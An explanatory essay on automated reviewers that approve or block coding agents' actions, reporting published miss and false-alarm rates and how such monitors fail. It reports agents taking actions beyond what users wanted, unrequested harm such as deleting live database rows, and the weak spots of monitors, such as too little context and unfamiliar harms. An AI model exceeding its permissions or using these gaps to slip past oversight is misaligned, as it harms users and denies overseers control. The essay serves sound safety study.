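OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted area of the computer called a sandbox. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that after a refusal, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. The agent found a safer way in four of the seven cases.

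The two companies have published these error rates:

| Judge | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents | 0.4% false alarms |
| Anthropic's classifier | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| Anthropic's classifier | 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% refused |
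| OpenAI's reviewer | Invented actions that went too far | 9.7% missed |

The 0.9 per cent figure is an upper limit on needless refusals, since some of the refusals may have been right. The most realistic test of misses has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate there could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, Anthropic's error rates of 0.4 per cent for harmless actions and 17 per cent for dangerous ones imply that, out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, but they would do little harm because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The 17 dangerous actions that got through might be irreversible. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes systems.

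In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test on 128 scenarios, all with ambiguous permission. Auto mode as a whole let through 81 per cent of the risky actions, and many risky actions never reached the classifier. These scenarios are much harder than ordinary work, so the figure does not estimate the everyday miss rate.

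Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic had a model rate the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

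### Do people and models agree about risk?

People agree much more about the risks of agents' actions than about harmful text. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), four people rated the same 100 groups of tasks on scales from 0 to 3. They gave identical ratings 91.5 per cent of the time for the risk of the agent's tool use, but only 49.6 per cent for helpfulness. Counting ratings one point apart as agreement raised the figure for risk only to 91.7 per cent. So when people disagreed about risk, they nearly always differed by at least two points, which looks more like a different view of the case than a small difference in strictness.

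In *AURA-Eval* (2026), all three labellers agreed in 70 of 84 cases on whether an action was safe. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two labellers agreed on 210 of 216 runs in which an agent operated a computer.

These figures probably overstate how much people's values agree. Two members of the research team labelled *LPS-Bench*, using a safety criterion supplied with each case rather than choosing their own. *AURA-Eval* gave its labellers detailed definitions and dropped eight samples that were ambiguous or had several defensible labels.

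Model judges come close to the human labels in such tests. In *AgentBoundary*, the model judge's rating of tool risk was within one point of the human rating 96.7 per cent of the time. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports Cohen's kappa values of 0.72 and 0.82 between a model and human judges, on 25 cases each, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*EMBGuard* (2026), a paper on household robots, had GPT-4o, now an old model, and three students judge whether two descriptions referred to the same hazard. It reports an agreement of 0.90 between GPT-4o and the students' majority view. However, GPT-4o treated paper caught in a hair straightener and a hair straightener lying on paper as different hazards, whereas people saw the same fire risk in both. The paper concludes that, despite the high agreement, a model judge is not the best way to evaluate safety-critical systems.

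### Whose judgment does the policy contain?

A written policy can convey far more about values than a set of blocks. In Pong, the blocks carried only about as much information as one sentence. A written rule can include a reason, an exception or a degree of severity, and a language model can apply it to commands that nobody has labelled.

Anthropic writes the default rules for its classifier, and users and administrators can change what is trusted, blocked or allowed. By default, only the code repository the agent is working in is trusted. The model's training text also influences how it interprets the rules and any changes to them, and nobody chose that influence rule by rule.

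Most of the rules also depend on consent. The same deletion can be a disaster or a routine job, depending on whether the user asked for it. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's reviewer may approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Such rules differ from the definition of a catastrophe as something unacceptable under any circumstances. Anthropic's ban on sending secrets outside comes closer, because the classifier should refuse even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

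Consent protects the user better than it protects anyone else. If a user tells an agent to publish a file of customers' addresses, the customers have not consented. Some of the rules, such as those on shared systems, cover other people's interests, but the customers had no part in writing them.

Learning from each user's own interventions would draw on more people's judgments, but those judgments would cover much more than harm. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web agent on 400 tasks. Some rarely intervened, some intervened constantly, some took over late and kept control, and others made brief corrections and handed control back.

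Users stepped in to correct errors, to express preferences they hadn't mentioned, to help with awkward websites and sometimes to prevent an irreversible mistake. Models trained on these records predicted interventions over 60 per cent better than untrained ones. The researchers left out users who rarely stepped in, so the models were not trained on what those users tolerated.

### What about new kinds of harm?

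Classifiers that detect harmful text do not necessarily detect harmful actions. In the *StepSafe* tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 47 per cent of the unsafe runs, and Qwen3Guard, another general text classifier, missed 75.6 per cent. Gu and colleagues point out that the violations often look harmless by themselves. Copying a file, for example, involves no harmful text, even when the copy goes to the wrong person.

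Anthropic has some evidence that its classifier can handle new examples. The safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of difficult invented cases, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier on other cases that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the cases the original had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But both sets covered the same broad areas, such as data leaks, so this tested unfamiliar examples more than unfamiliar kinds of harm.

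Testing a monitor on a new kind of harm requires a harm that is missing from the rules, the labelled examples and the training text, and the last condition is very hard to meet. *StepSafe*'s training runs contain almost no environmental damage and almost no cases where the policy itself is faulty, so its overall scores do not show how well the monitor would handle either. A monitor that checks actions against a policy is especially weak when the policy is wrong.

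Some harms seem new only because the judge lacks the facts to recognise them as familiar ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it has too little information about the user's systems. Much of the improvement after Apollo's first test came from supplying such facts, for example whether a repository is public. Even a judge that treats leaks as harmful needs this fact to distinguish a leak from a routine push to the team's private repository.
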